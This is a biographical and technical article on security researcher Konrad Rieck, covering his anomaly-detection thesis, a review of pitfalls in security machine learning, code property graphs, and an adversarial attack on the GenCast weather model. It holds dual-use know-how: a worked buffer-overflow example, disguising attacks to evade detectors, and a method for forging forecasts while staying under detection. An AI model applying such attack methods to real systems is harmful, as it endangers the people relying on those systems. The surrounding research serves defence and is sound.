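# Konrad Rieck: career and work on machine learning and computer security

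## Rieck's posts, collaborators, grants and awards

Konrad Rieck is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning and computer security. He holds the Chair of Machine Learning and Security at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and is a deputy director of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which includes his chair. According to his homepage, he builds learning systems that protect computers and find security problems automatically, and he studies the security and privacy of AI by developing new attacks and defences.

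A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a program or input that uses one. *Malware* is software written to do harm. *Intrusion detection* means watching network traffic or computers for signs of an attack. An attack is any attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a resource, such as eavesdropping on a connection, tampering with files or misusing someone's hardware.

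Security products have traditionally detected intrusions with *signatures*, stored patterns that each identify one known attack. Somebody has to inspect a new attack by hand, write a signature and distribute it. Rieck (2009) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning for Application-Layer Intrusion Detection*, that worms and other new attacks have done severe damage during this delay. In *anomaly detection*, a program learns what normal data look like and reports what deviates from them. It can therefore catch new attacks, though it can also raise an alarm over something unusual but legitimate.

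### From Fraunhofer FIRST to BIFOLD

In his final year as a student at the Free University of Berlin, Rieck gave a talk on fuzzy cryptographic fingerprints at the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German association of hackers. He already had "7 years of fun and pain" with computer security, according to the short biography in CCC's *Konrad Rieck*. He spoke at the congress again in 2005, on applied machine learning. By then he was working on adaptive intrusion detection in the Intelligent Data Analysis group at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin, according to the speaker page Chaos Communication Congress' *Konrad Rieck*.

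That work became Rieck's thesis, which presents a learning system for detecting unknown attacks in network traffic. He defended it at TU Berlin on 6 July 2009. The first referee was Klaus-Robert Müller, a professor at TU Berlin whose machine learning group Rieck thanks in the acknowledgements. The other referees were John McHugh of Dalhousie University and Pavel Laskov of the University of Tübingen, and Klaus Obermayer of TU Berlin chaired the committee. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the research through two successive projects, MIND and ReMIND.

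Rieck stayed in Berlin for about two years after his doctorate. *Publications by Konrad Rieck* lists four technical reports for 2009 and 2010, two from TU Berlin, one from Fraunhofer FIRST, and one from the University of Mannheim, which he wrote with three others. In July 2011 he still gave TU Berlin as his affiliation at a European workshop on systems security, but the closing slide of his *Computer Security and Machine Learning* (2011) announced a research group "Located at the University of Göttingen (soon)". In the same slides, he argued for such a group on the grounds that there was a large body of research on learning-based security but almost no practical product, and that progress needed people who worked in both fields.

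His technical reports were published under Göttingen's name from 2013 to 2015 and TU Braunschweig's in 2016. He was a professor by the summer of 2014, when he taught a seminar on current security research, listed in the University of Göttingen's *Recent Advances in Computer Security*. His four assistants were Fabian Yamaguchi, Daniel Arp, Hugo Gascon and Christian Wressnegger. All four moved with him to TU Braunschweig, where they appear as members of his team in a photograph the university published for a prize in 2016.

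Rieck headed the Institute of System Security in Braunschweig and was also dean of studies for computer science from 2019 to 2021, according to his university page. In 2019 he won two of the university's teaching prizes, one for the best lecture and one for the best lab course.

On 1 January 2023 Rieck returned to TU Berlin as chair of a new group within BIFOLD, where he had already been a fellow while in Braunschweig. He gave BIFOLD as his reason for returning, praising it in the institute's *Welcome Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* (2023) for "gradually combining all key areas of AI". His former institute in Braunschweig has had no staff of its own since, and TU Braunschweig lists Martin Johns, a frequent co-author of Rieck's, as its acting head.

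Rieck was a guest professor at TU Wien in Vienna for part of 2024. BIFOLD has appointed him deputy director, together with Begüm Demir, who works on satellite data, and Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon who develops AI for medicine. The three support the institute's two directors, one of whom is Müller, the first referee of Rieck's thesis.

### Collaborators and students

Laskov was the closest of the early collaborators. He co-wrote twelve of the seventeen publications on Rieck's list for 2005 to 2008, and in the thesis Rieck calls him "colleague, mentor and friend". The two worked on detecting unknown network attacks and on the underlying computation, especially fast ways to measure the similarity of two data sequences. They also worked with Müller and two engineers, Stefan Wahl and Peter Domschitz, to build a detector for abnormal messages in internet telephony. Müller and Rieck later published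 a faster method for comparing tree-shaped data, such as the grammatical structure of a network message.

Tammo Krueger, a colleague in the ReMIND team, also co-authored that method, but most of his work with Rieck was closer to deployment. They designed a detector that sits directly in the path of network traffic (2008), a web application firewall that repairs suspicious requests (2010) and Cujo, which detects web pages that attack a visitor's browser (2010).

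From 2008, Rieck and Thorsten Holz developed methods for sorting malicious programs by what they do when run. They also published Botzilla, a system that recognises the network traffic of malware contacting its operators. Holz has remained connected with the group, as a referee of a doctoral thesis in 2018 and as a co-author in 2023.

Rieck did much of the work he is known for with his students and assistants at Göttingen and Braunschweig. Yamaguchi, whom BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* lists as his former PhD student, worked with him from 2011 on using machine learning to find vulnerabilities. Their best-known result is the code property graph, a representation of a program that an analyst can search for flaws. TU Berlin's *Research Team* lists Yamaguchi's later affiliations as the company ShiftLeft and Stellenbosch University.

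In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Efficient Machine Learning for Attack Detection*, Wressnegger (2018) recalls writing to Rieck "out of the blue" and asking for an internship or "something", without funding. Rieck suggested that he apply for a doctoral position at the next call a few months later. He did, began in Berlin, and defended in Braunschweig on 16 November 2018, with Rieck as first referee and Holz as second. Detectors need regular retraining as threats change, so in the thesis Wressnegger developed methods whose training time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. He is now a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

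Arp, Gascon, Erwin Quiring and Alexander Warnecke are also past members of the group, though TU Berlin does not name their supervisors. Their subjects differ a good deal:

- Arp was the first author of Drebin (2014), a detector of Android malware that runs on the phone and explains its decisions, and later of "Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security", on common errors in the field's experiments. He is now a professor at TU Wien.
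- Gascon worked on Android malware as well, on the automatic testing of undocumented network protocols, and on recognising fraudulent emails aimed at one particular person. He is now a professor at Comillas Pontifical University.
- Quiring studied attacks on learning systems. One kind uses a picture that turns into a different picture when a computer shrinks it, which many AI systems do to every image before they analyse it. Another misleads programs that identify a programmer by coding style. He went to Ruhr University Bochum.
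- Warnecke compared methods for explaining the decisions of neural networks in security, and worked on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. He defended his thesis on 16 April 2024 and went to the software company Databricks.

Four of the group's thirteen past members are professors. Most of the others work at companies, including Amazon, Volkswagen, SAP and the energy supplier Vattenfall.

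Rieck has published repeatedly with two outside researchers, Battista Biggio and Lorenzo Cavallaro. In 2014, Rieck and Biggio showed how an attacker could feed misleading samples to a system that groups malware and so disrupt it, a technique called poisoning. In 2017, they and several colleagues published a way of making an Android malware detector harder to evade. Cavallaro co-wrote "Dos and Don'ts" and the two shorter versions later published in magazines.

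Thorsten Eisenhofer, a postdoctoral researcher, is Rieck's most frequent senior co-author in the present Berlin group. They study adversarial inputs, which are data altered slightly so that a learning system gives a wrong answer. In 2023, with Holz and others, they attacked the software that some conferences use to match submitted papers with reviewers, and in 2025 they turned to AI weather forecasts. The group's other postdoctoral researcher, Anne Josiane Kouam, works on privacy in mobile systems. In 2026 she, Rieck and three colleagues published a large study of phishing messages that language models tailor to their recipients.

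### Grants

Rieck's public funding comes from three main sources. The German Research Foundation (DFG) pays for basic research at universities, and DFG's *Professor Dr. Konrad Rieck* lists three grants with him as applicant. He also takes part in CASA, a large DFG-funded research cluster on computer security that has financed several of his smaller projects. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research supports joint projects with industry and other institutes. In 2021, the European Research Council (ERC) awarded him a Consolidator Grant, which is for researchers some years past the doctorate.

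| Project | Funder | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVIL | DFG | 2013–2016 | Finding vulnerabilities in source code with machine learning |
| TWINS | DFG | 2018–2022 | Attacks common to machine learning and digital watermarks |
| ELSA | DFG, through CASA | 2019–2022 | Explaining the decisions of learning systems in security |
| PACO | DFG, through CASA | 2020–2023 | Vulnerabilities that arise when programs read the same data differently |
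| TELLY | DFG, through CASA | 2023–2026 | Limits of machine learning in finding vulnerabilities |
| ALISON | DFG | 2023–2026 | Attacks on systems that learn from structured data |
| AIGENCY | Federal Ministry of Education and Research | 2023–2026 | Opportunities and risks of generative AI in security |
| MALFOY | ERC | from 2023 | Use of machine learning by attackers, and defences against it |
| DISTEL | DFG, through CASA | 2026–2029 | Security differences between variants and installations of language models |

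The table leaves out most of the ministry's money. TU Berlin's *Research Projects* lists nine projects with ministry funding since 2011, all with outside partners, who give some idea of who has wanted this research. Vattenfall joined a project on attacks against industrial networks, and the online retailer Zalando joined one on organised fraud. Spiegel Online and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took part in a study of propaganda on social networks. The partners in a digital forensics project included the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Office for Information Security. AIGENCY's partners are the research institutes Fraunhofer AISEC and CISPA, the Free University of Berlin and the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

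The projects from Göttingen mostly use machine learning to protect other systems, such as a telephone network, a factory or a piece of software. From TWINS onwards, a growing share concern attacks on learning systems themselves. The next project, AMIRA, which BIFOLD will fund from 2027 to 2030, continues in that direction. Its subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model by its internal workings. According to TU Berlin's *Welcome and Overview*, the project will cover how an adversary could manipulate a model or its inputs so that such an explanation is false.

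### Awards

| Year | Award | Work honoured |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | CAST/GI Dissertation Award IT-Security | Doctoral thesis |
| 2012 | Outstanding Paper, Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) | Finding vulnerabilities through the syntax of source code |
| 2014 | Google Faculty Research Award | Project on finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs |
| 2016 | Best Paper, DIMVA conference | Analysis and detection of malware in Flash files |
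| 2016 | German Prize for IT-Security, second place | Joern, a system for finding vulnerabilities |
| 2020 | Winner, Microsoft MLSEC competition | Entry in the defence challenge |
| 2021 | Best Paper, AISEC workshop | Explaining neural networks that search for vulnerabilities |
| 2022 | Distinguished Paper, USENIX Security | "Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" |
| 2024 | Test-of-Time Award, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Code property graphs (2014) |
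| 2024 | Distinguished Paper, USENIX Security | Testing websites for hidden script-injection flaws |
| 2025 | Distinguished Paper, ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) | Attack on AI weather forecasting |
| 2025 | Test-of-Time Award, ACSAC | Cujo (2010) |

The two Test-of-Time Awards are probably the best evidence of lasting influence, because a jury gives them years after publication, when it can see how other researchers have used the work. BIFOLD describes the IEEE symposium as the oldest and most important conference in computer security. One award is for a method of defence, and the other is for a method of finding flaws, which both attackers and defenders can use.

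Rieck shared nearly all of his awards. He, Arp, Gascon, Wressnegger, Yamaguchi and Alwin Maier won second place and 60,000 euros in the German Prize for IT-Security for their system Joern, which a jury chose from 45 entries (TU Darmstadt, *6. Deutscher IT-Sicherheitspreis in Darmstadt verliehen*, 2016). The prize is for innovations that have a market. Joern's stated purpose was to help find and fix flaws like Heartbleed and Shellshock, two vulnerabilities in widely used software that became public in 2014.

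### Editing and reviewing

Rieck edited the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) with Somesh Jha in 2025 and with Rachel Cummings in 2026. The conference, which held its fourth meeting in 2026, covers the security of learning systems, the subject of the second half of his career. He had earlier edited the proceedings of several smaller meetings, including the 2013 DIMVA conference on intrusions and malware, a 2019 workshop on deep learning and security (with Biggio), and a European workshop on systems security the same year (with Cavallaro).

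Rieck also reviews many papers. His homepage lists ten reviewing awards from 2015 to 2026, the latest from CCS. He writes there that reviewing is fun "most of the time", and he publishes plots of the number and length of his reviews.

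## Can machine learning detect unknown attacks?

Rieck concludes in his thesis that machine learning can detect unknown attacks, and his prototype detected most of the attacks that were new to it in traffic recorded at two servers. It is much less clear whether such a detector would keep working for months in a live network. Rieck later co-wrote a critical review of how researchers in his field test such systems.

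### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Rieck begins his case for machine learning with the delay between a new attack and a signature that can detect it. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 75,000 computers within ten minutes. Attackers can also vary an attack's machine code automatically so that no two copies look alike, and a signature for one copy may miss another.

This variety is also why he trained on ordinary traffic rather than on examples of attacks. A program that learns from known attacks needs a representative collection of them, and he thought nobody could assemble one. Training on ordinary traffic assumes that most of it is legitimate and that attacks differ from it in something the detector measures. If either assumption is false, he wrote, anomaly detection fails by design.

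The method has four steps:

1. Take everything a client sends to a server during one connection (a "message" from here on) and cut it into all its overlapping strings of length *q*. With *q* = 2, the message "abac" gives ab, ba and ac.
2. Treat every possible string as one dimension of a space. A message has the coordinate 1 in a dimension if it contains that string, and 0 if it does not.
3. Compare messages with a kernel function.
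4. Find the centre of the normal messages, and score each new message by its distance from that centre. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A *kernel function* takes two objects and returns the inner product of their vectors. In other words, it multiplies the two coordinates in each dimension and adds up the results:

κ(x, z) = Σ φ_w(x) · φ_w(z)

Here *w* runs over all possible strings, and φ_w(x) is the coordinate of message *x* for the string *w*. When every coordinate is 1 or 0, the kernel is the number of distinct strings the two messages share.

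The kernel makes the method computationally practical. A byte has 256 possible values, so strings of length 3 already give almost 17 million dimensions. But a message of *m* bytes contains at most *m* different strings, and all its other coordinates are 0. A program can keep each message's strings in a sorted list and compare two lists in one pass, without writing out the full vectors.

Suppose that the only normal messages are "abab" and "abac", and that *q* = 2:

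| Message | ab | ba | ac | xx | Squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abab | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| abac | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Centre of the two | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| xxxx | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.25 |

The kernel gives the same distances without the coordinates. For a new message *z* and *n* normal messages, the squared distance is

κ(z, z) − (2/n) Σ κ(z, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

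where the last sum runs over all pairs of normal messages, including each message with itself. For "xxxx" the first term is 1, because the message contains one distinct string. The second is 0, because it shares no string with the normal messages. The third is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25, and the total is 3.25.

A message such as "abax", with a single unfamiliar string, would score 1.25. Whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold.

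Rieck's prototype, Sandy, refines the fourth step. A plain average shifts if some training messages are unnoticed attacks. Sandy therefore uses a *one-class support vector machine*, which fits a small sphere around the normal messages but lets some lie outside it at a penalty. The centre of the sphere is a weighted average of the messages, and the plain average is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

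### How Sandy performed

Rieck recorded 145,069 web (HTTP) connections over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST in April 2007. For file transfers (FTP), he used 21,770 connections from ten days of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in January 2003. He then launched 151 variants of 45 attacks, most of them from a common hacking toolkit, against decoy servers in a virtual network and mixed them into the traffic. He changed addresses, host names and directory names so that the attacks matched the real servers.

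In each of 20 runs, he drew 7,500 messages at random and divided them equally between training, tuning and testing. He used some of the attacks to tune the settings and kept the rest for the test. Sandy detected 97% of the unseen web attacks and 80% of the unseen FTP attacks. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless messages that it wrongly reported, was below 0.002%. The experiment could not have measured a lower rate, because 0.002% is one message in 50,000, the total number of harmless messages tested across the runs.

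Snort, a popular detector that relies on signatures, did worse although it had an easier task, because almost all the attacks had been public for months when Rieck downloaded its signatures in July 2008. Rieck (2011) reported in *Self-Learning Network Intrusion Detection* that Snort's detection rate for web attacks levelled off at 80%. It also raised false alarms over harmless downloads of a package named "shadow-utils", because one of its rules matched the word "shadow".

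The comparison with other learning systems was closer. Anagram, a 2006 detector, stores the strings found in normal traffic and measures what share of a new message's strings are unfamiliar. With clean training data, it performed slightly worse than Sandy on web traffic and slightly better on FTP. Sandy had a larger advantage when Rieck put attacks into the training data. With one attack in every 200 training messages, Sandy found over 65% of the web attacks and over 45% of the FTP attacks, while Anagram found 42% and 30% at the same false-positive rate.

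He also disguised four web attacks as normal traffic. The simple disguise added the ordinary headers that Google's web crawler sends. The elaborate one encrypted the attack's machine code so that it contained many common strings, and filled the unused space with more of them. Catching every disguised copy produced at most two false alarms in 50,000 messages. Rieck did not check whether the elaborately disguised attacks still worked. This probably favoured the attacker, because a real attacker would have to keep the attacks working.

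A weakness of random sampling is that Sandy could train on Friday's traffic and be tested on Monday's. In a last experiment, the most realistic of his tests, Rieck kept the order of events. He trained Sandy on the first five days, with a threshold fixed in advance, and tested it on the last five days and attacks published from 2005 onwards. Sandy still performed well, finding 35 of 43 web attacks (81%) with no false alarms in 87,382 connections, and all 26 FTP attacks with two false alarms in 9,305.

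Sandy could process 26 to 61 megabits of incoming data per second on a single processor core of the time. That was enough for a medium-sized service but not for a large network's backbone. It also had to read the traffic before encryption. Ten days of data could not show how well it would work as a service and its users changed over months, and Rieck left that question to later research.

### From network traffic to malware

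The same geometry can be applied to data other than network traffic. In 2011 Rieck named two other successful uses, analysing malware behaviour and detecting malicious web pages with Cujo. For malware, the "message" is a record of what a program does when it runs, and programs with similar records belong in the same group.

The malware work also exposed a gap in the tests of Sandy. The attacks in Sandy's training data represented ones that had slipped in unnoticed, and Rieck wrote that this set-up did not reflect deliberate manipulation. In 2014, he and Biggio published a poisoning attack on malware grouping that used such manipulation.

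Drebin, the Android malware detector of 2014, differs further from the thesis because it learns from apps already labelled harmless or malicious, and so is not an anomaly detector. It can recognise a malicious app that nobody has seen before, but only if the app resembles known malware in some way, so it detects "unknown" attacks in a weaker sense than in the thesis.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection

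Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against this line of research in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why anomaly detection did well in published experiments but was rarely used in real networks. One of their answers was that real traffic is extremely diverse, so a threshold that works on test data may perform quite differently elsewhere. Another was the "semantic gap", since these systems report that something is unusual but the person on duty needs to know whether it is an attack. They also criticised how researchers evaluate such systems.

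Rieck gave two responses in 2011 that seem somewhat inconsistent. In the summary of his thesis, submitted in April, he cited their paper as an example of the "recurring preconceptions in the security community" that Sandy's results went against. In his July talk, "Worst Enemies or Best Friends?", he admitted that practical products were lacking and described a debate stuck between people who say "This doesn't work!" and people who say "That's already solved!". According to Rieck, a usable system must be effective and fast, let its operators understand and control it, and withstand attempts at evasion.

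Sandy partly addressed all of these. The thesis includes a method that colours the parts of a message responsible for a high score, which helps with the semantic gap. But Sommer and Paxson's objection was about deployment, and on this point they had the stronger argument, because Rieck had not deployed Sandy. He wrote that German privacy rules made a test on live traffic problematic.

### Ten pitfalls

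Nine years later, Rieck and seven others took up the problem in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020). They described ten common mistakes and looked for them in 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favour.

The table shows the share of papers in which each mistake was fully present. The figures come from *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, the shorter version that Arp, Quiring and colleagues published in 2024.

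| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | The system learns from information it would not have in practice, such as later data | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figure hides what matters in use, such as false alarms | 33% |
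| Spurious correlations | The system learns a shortcut that has nothing to do with security | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers compare their system with too few others, or none | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some of the labels used for training are wrong | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune the settings on the test data | 10% |
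| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret a result | 10% |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems. The reviewers also wrote to the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the problems, and 92% said that testing systems only in the lab was common in the field.

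The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its error rates without considering how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and there is one attack for every 100 harmless events. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

To find out how much such mistakes matter, Arp and colleagues repeated experiments in four areas, including one that used Drebin's method. Researchers often collect harmless Android apps from Google's store but most of their malware from Chinese app markets, and the team found a similar bias in Drebin's own data. They trained a classifier with Drebin's features on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets, and it detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google's store, it detected 84.6%. In the mixed data, the address play.google.com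 was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to distinguish the markets. Accuracy, the share of all apps judged correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% when all the apps came from Google's store, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

The other three cases went as follows:

- **Finding vulnerabilities.** VulDeePecker, a neural network, found 81.8% of the flawed pieces of code in a test set. A simple linear model with one eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% at the same false-positive rate. The network seemed to rely on accidental features of the data, such as particular buffer sizes.
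- **Identifying programmers by style.** Two systems had learned from entries to a programming contest, where people paste the same template into every solution. Accuracy dropped by 48% when the team removed unused code from the test files. After retraining without that code, the loss was only 6% to 7%.
- **Detecting intrusions.** Kitsune combines 13 small neural networks and takes 115 measurements of each packet. It detected 88.2% of the attack traffic in a recorded infection, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets per ten seconds detected 99.6%. The recorded attack was so loud that almost anything would have noticed it.

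### What the criticism leaves standing

These findings weaken Drebin's results the most. Drebin was one of the 30 papers, so it had at least three of the problems, and the re-test suggests that biased data can add more than ten percentage points to the detection rate of a system like it. Even the 84.6% is generous, because the team deliberately ignored the order in which the apps appeared. Still, a classifier that finds most malware without the shortcut has learned some of what distinguishes malware from harmless apps.

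The review did not cover Rieck's thesis, but by the same standard the thesis does better than many of the later papers. Rieck tuned Sandy on separate data, compared it with four other systems, tested it on disguised attacks and concentrated on very low false-positive rates. Fraunhofer's web server had about 16,000 connections a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.002% would mean a false alarm roughly every three days, while a rate of 1% would mean 160 a day.

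The weak point in this evidence is the sampling. Sandy's normal traffic came from real servers and its attacks from a virtual network, much as Drebin's harmless and malicious apps tended to come from different app stores. Rieck removed the obvious traces of this difference, but subtler ones may have remained and made the attacks easier to spot. He also had only one server for each protocol. His results are good evidence that a program can recognise unknown attacks on a service whose normal traffic it has just learned, but weak evidence about other networks, or about the same one a year later.

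Rieck seems to have come to accept much of this. In 2011 he listed Sommer and Paxson's work among the preconceptions. In the 2020 review, Arp and colleagues describe it as a "seminal study" and repeat its call to test learning systems in the real world.

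## Studying security from the attacker's side

Much of Rieck's work since 2011 rests on the idea that researchers should find flaws and invent attacks before criminals do, so that defenders have time to prepare. Intrusion detection, by contrast, begins when an attack is already under way. Finding flaws first has worked well for ordinary software, where a developer can fix a flaw once somebody reports it. The benefit is harder to judge for attacks on AI systems, because some of those have no good defence yet.

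### From one known flaw to MALFOY

A flaw in one part of a program is often a sign of others. Programmers copy and paste code and fall into the same habits when using a program's interfaces, according to Black Hat's announcement of a conference talk, *Vulnerability Extrapolation or 'Give me more Bugs like that, please?'* (2011). In *Vulnerability Extrapolation* (2011), Yamaguchi, Lindner and Rieck based a search method on this observation. The method turns code into vectors, as Sandy did with network messages, and learns how the code typically uses interfaces. An analyst who knows one flawed function can then read the most similar code first. The researchers tried the method on FFmpeg, a video library.

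A year later, *Generalized Vulnerability Extrapolation using Abstract Syntax Trees* (Yamaguchi, Lottmann and Rieck, 2012) presented a method for comparing the structure of functions, treating each as a mixture of recurring patterns. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested it on four open-source projects (LibTIFF, FFmpeg, Pidgin and Asterisk) and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in three of them after inspecting only a small fraction of the code.

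The same search would also be useful to an attacker. The 2011 paper called finding vulnerabilities a fascinating task "for blackhats as well as whitehats" (criminal and well-meaning hackers). iTnews quoted the passage in *Manual vulnerability discovery gets smarter, faster*.

*Offensive security* is the study of how to attack systems. Rieck used the term in the title of a keynote, "Off the Beaten Path: Machine Learning for Offensive Security", listed in dblp's *6th AISec@CCS 2013* for a workshop in Berlin on 4 November 2013. The title suggests he thought few people were using machine learning this way.

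He still held this view in March 2022, when his university announced the ERC grant for MALFOY (Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security). The project receives almost €2 million from 2023 to 2027. *Boosting cybersecurity against AI-based attacks*, the project's description in the EU research database CORDIS, calls the question "how would a hacker use machine learning?" largely unexplored.

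In TU Braunschweig's *Prof. Konrad Rieck receives ERC Consolidator Grant* (2022), Rieck said he wanted to learn where and how machine learning "might facilitate exploitation of computer vulnerabilities", and how to counter it. His team would take the hacker's position and explore how learning algorithms could search for vulnerabilities, analyse them and prepare exploits. It would then design defences, assuming that attackers already have such tools.

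The results so far cover more topics than this plan. CORDIS's *Machine Learning for Offensive Computer Security* lists eight publications. One is the attack on software that matches papers with reviewers, but another is a large survey of email server settings, and a third compares programs that read JSON, a common data format.

### Code property graphs

Vulnerability extrapolation needs a known flaw to start from. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, let the analyst describe a type of flaw directly and then search a whole program for it. Take these three lines:

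```
1  unsigned n = length_from_user();
2  char buffer[64];
3  memcpy(buffer, data, n);
```

Line 3 copies *n* bytes into a buffer that has room for 64. The user chooses *n*, and nothing checks it. If *n* is 500, the program overwrites the 436 bytes after the buffer in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a *buffer overflow* to run their own code.

Spotting this flaw takes three kinds of information, and compilers and analysis tools have long had a separate graph for each:

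| Graph | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract syntax tree | How each statement breaks down into parts | Line 3 is a call to `memcpy`, and *n* is its third argument, the number of bytes |
| Control-flow graph | The order in which statements can run | Line 1 leads to line 2, and line 2 to line 3 |
| Program dependence graph | Which statements use a value that another has set, or run only under some condition | Line 3 uses the *n* that line 1 set |

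All three graphs can share one node for each statement. A *code property graph* joins them at these nodes, so a search can switch from one kind of information to another along the way. The pattern for this flaw works as follows:

1. Find every call to `memcpy` and take its third argument, using the syntax tree.
2. Follow the dependence edges back to the statement that set this value, and continue only if the value came from a user.
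3. Look in the control-flow graph for a path from that statement to the copy on which nothing checks the value. If there is one, report the function.

Suppose the programmer adds "if (n > 64) return;" after line 1. Every path to the copy now includes a check, so the search reports nothing. It would also report nothing if the programmer mistyped the limit as 640, because Yamaguchi and colleagues accepted any comparison as a check. This reduced false alarms but missed some flaws.

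They tested the idea on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which many people had already audited. Their version had about 1.3 million lines of code, and its graph had 52 million nodes and 87 million edges. A laptop built the graph in 110 minutes and ran the searches in under 40 seconds. They found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities with four patterns. Kernel developers had fixed 17 by the time of the paper and were working on the last. A fuller version of the pattern above returned only eleven functions, seven of which contained a buffer overflow.

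Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted the 88 kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2012 into twelve types. The graph could describe ten of the types, but not design errors or race conditions, which depend on the timing of processes that run at once. The prototype also could not properly follow data from one function into another. This version used no machine learning, so a person had to write each pattern. Rieck said in BIFOLD's *IEEE Test-of-Time Award for Konrad Rieck* (2024) that the graphs are particularly useful for machine learning, because a model can learn patterns of insecure programming from them.

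The system became the open-source tool Joern. Its documentation, *Code Property Graph*, still credits the graph to the 2014 paper. Yamaguchi also used the research to found a company, which BIFOLD identifies as qwiet.ai.

### Forging a weather forecast

Rieck's group also attacks learning systems themselves. An attacker who has a model's parameters can calculate whether slightly raising each number in an input would push the model's answer up or down. The attacker then creates an adversarial input by shifting every number slightly in whichever direction moves the answer as intended. Each shift may be too small to notice, but a large input has millions of numbers, and the effects add up.

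The most elaborate example is *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), which describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that was then the most accurate AI system for weather forecasts. GenCast divides the globe into a grid. To predict the next state of the atmosphere, it takes the two most recent states and starts from random noise, which it removes in 40 steps. It then uses that prediction as input for the following one. At the resolution used in the study, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than five million values.

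Weather stations and satellites rarely measure exactly at a grid point. Forecasters therefore combine the measurements with an earlier short-range forecast to estimate the current state, a process called *data assimilation*. The estimate is always somewhat uncertain, and an attacker can hide small changes within that uncertainty.

Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model completely and can tamper with the data of one polar-orbiting satellite. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that forecasters assimilate, and nearly a hundred weather satellites belong to various countries. The attacker might be an intruder, or the country that operates the satellite. In simplified notation, the attacker solves this problem:

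minimise A(f(X₁ + δ₁, X₂ + δ₂)), where each variable's changes average zero and have a standard deviation of at most ε

X₁ and X₂ are the two recent states, δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes, *f* is the forecasting model, and A measures how far the forecast is from the one the attacker wants. Calculating the effect of every change through all 40 steps would take far too much computation, and GenCast's randomness makes the result vary from run to run. The new part of the attack is an approximation with only two steps, one at high noise and one at low noise.

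Imgrund and colleagues measured the size of the changes against the *background error*, the difference between a short-range forecast and the final estimate for the same moment. The attack could increase the noise by at most 0.25% of this error's standard deviation, which they considered cautious because an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the observation error. They also describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. This is a little misleading, because in the experiments the attack made tiny changes all over the grid, and the percentages refer to the added noise.

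They picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres at random, chose a random time in 2022 for each, and changed the data two days before that time. A forecast counted as extreme if it passed a threshold for the top 1% of deviations from normal.

| | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
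| Average change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit | +30.7 m/s | +24.6 °C | +221 mm in 12 hours |
| Chance that a statistical test detects the attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The added wind alone is close to hurricane strength. Two earlier attack methods never reached the thresholds for wind and precipitation within the limit.

The attack could also hide real disasters. Imgrund and colleagues used data from two and a half days before the peak of each event. They removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. They targeted only the eastern part of the 2006 European heat wave, but the extreme temperatures disappeared from neighbouring areas as well. The altered forecast was so cold, at 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, that a meteorologist would surely have questioned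 it.

The detection rates in the table are higher than the defender would achieve in practice. They were calculated as if the normal noise never changed and the weather service knew it exactly, and neither is true.

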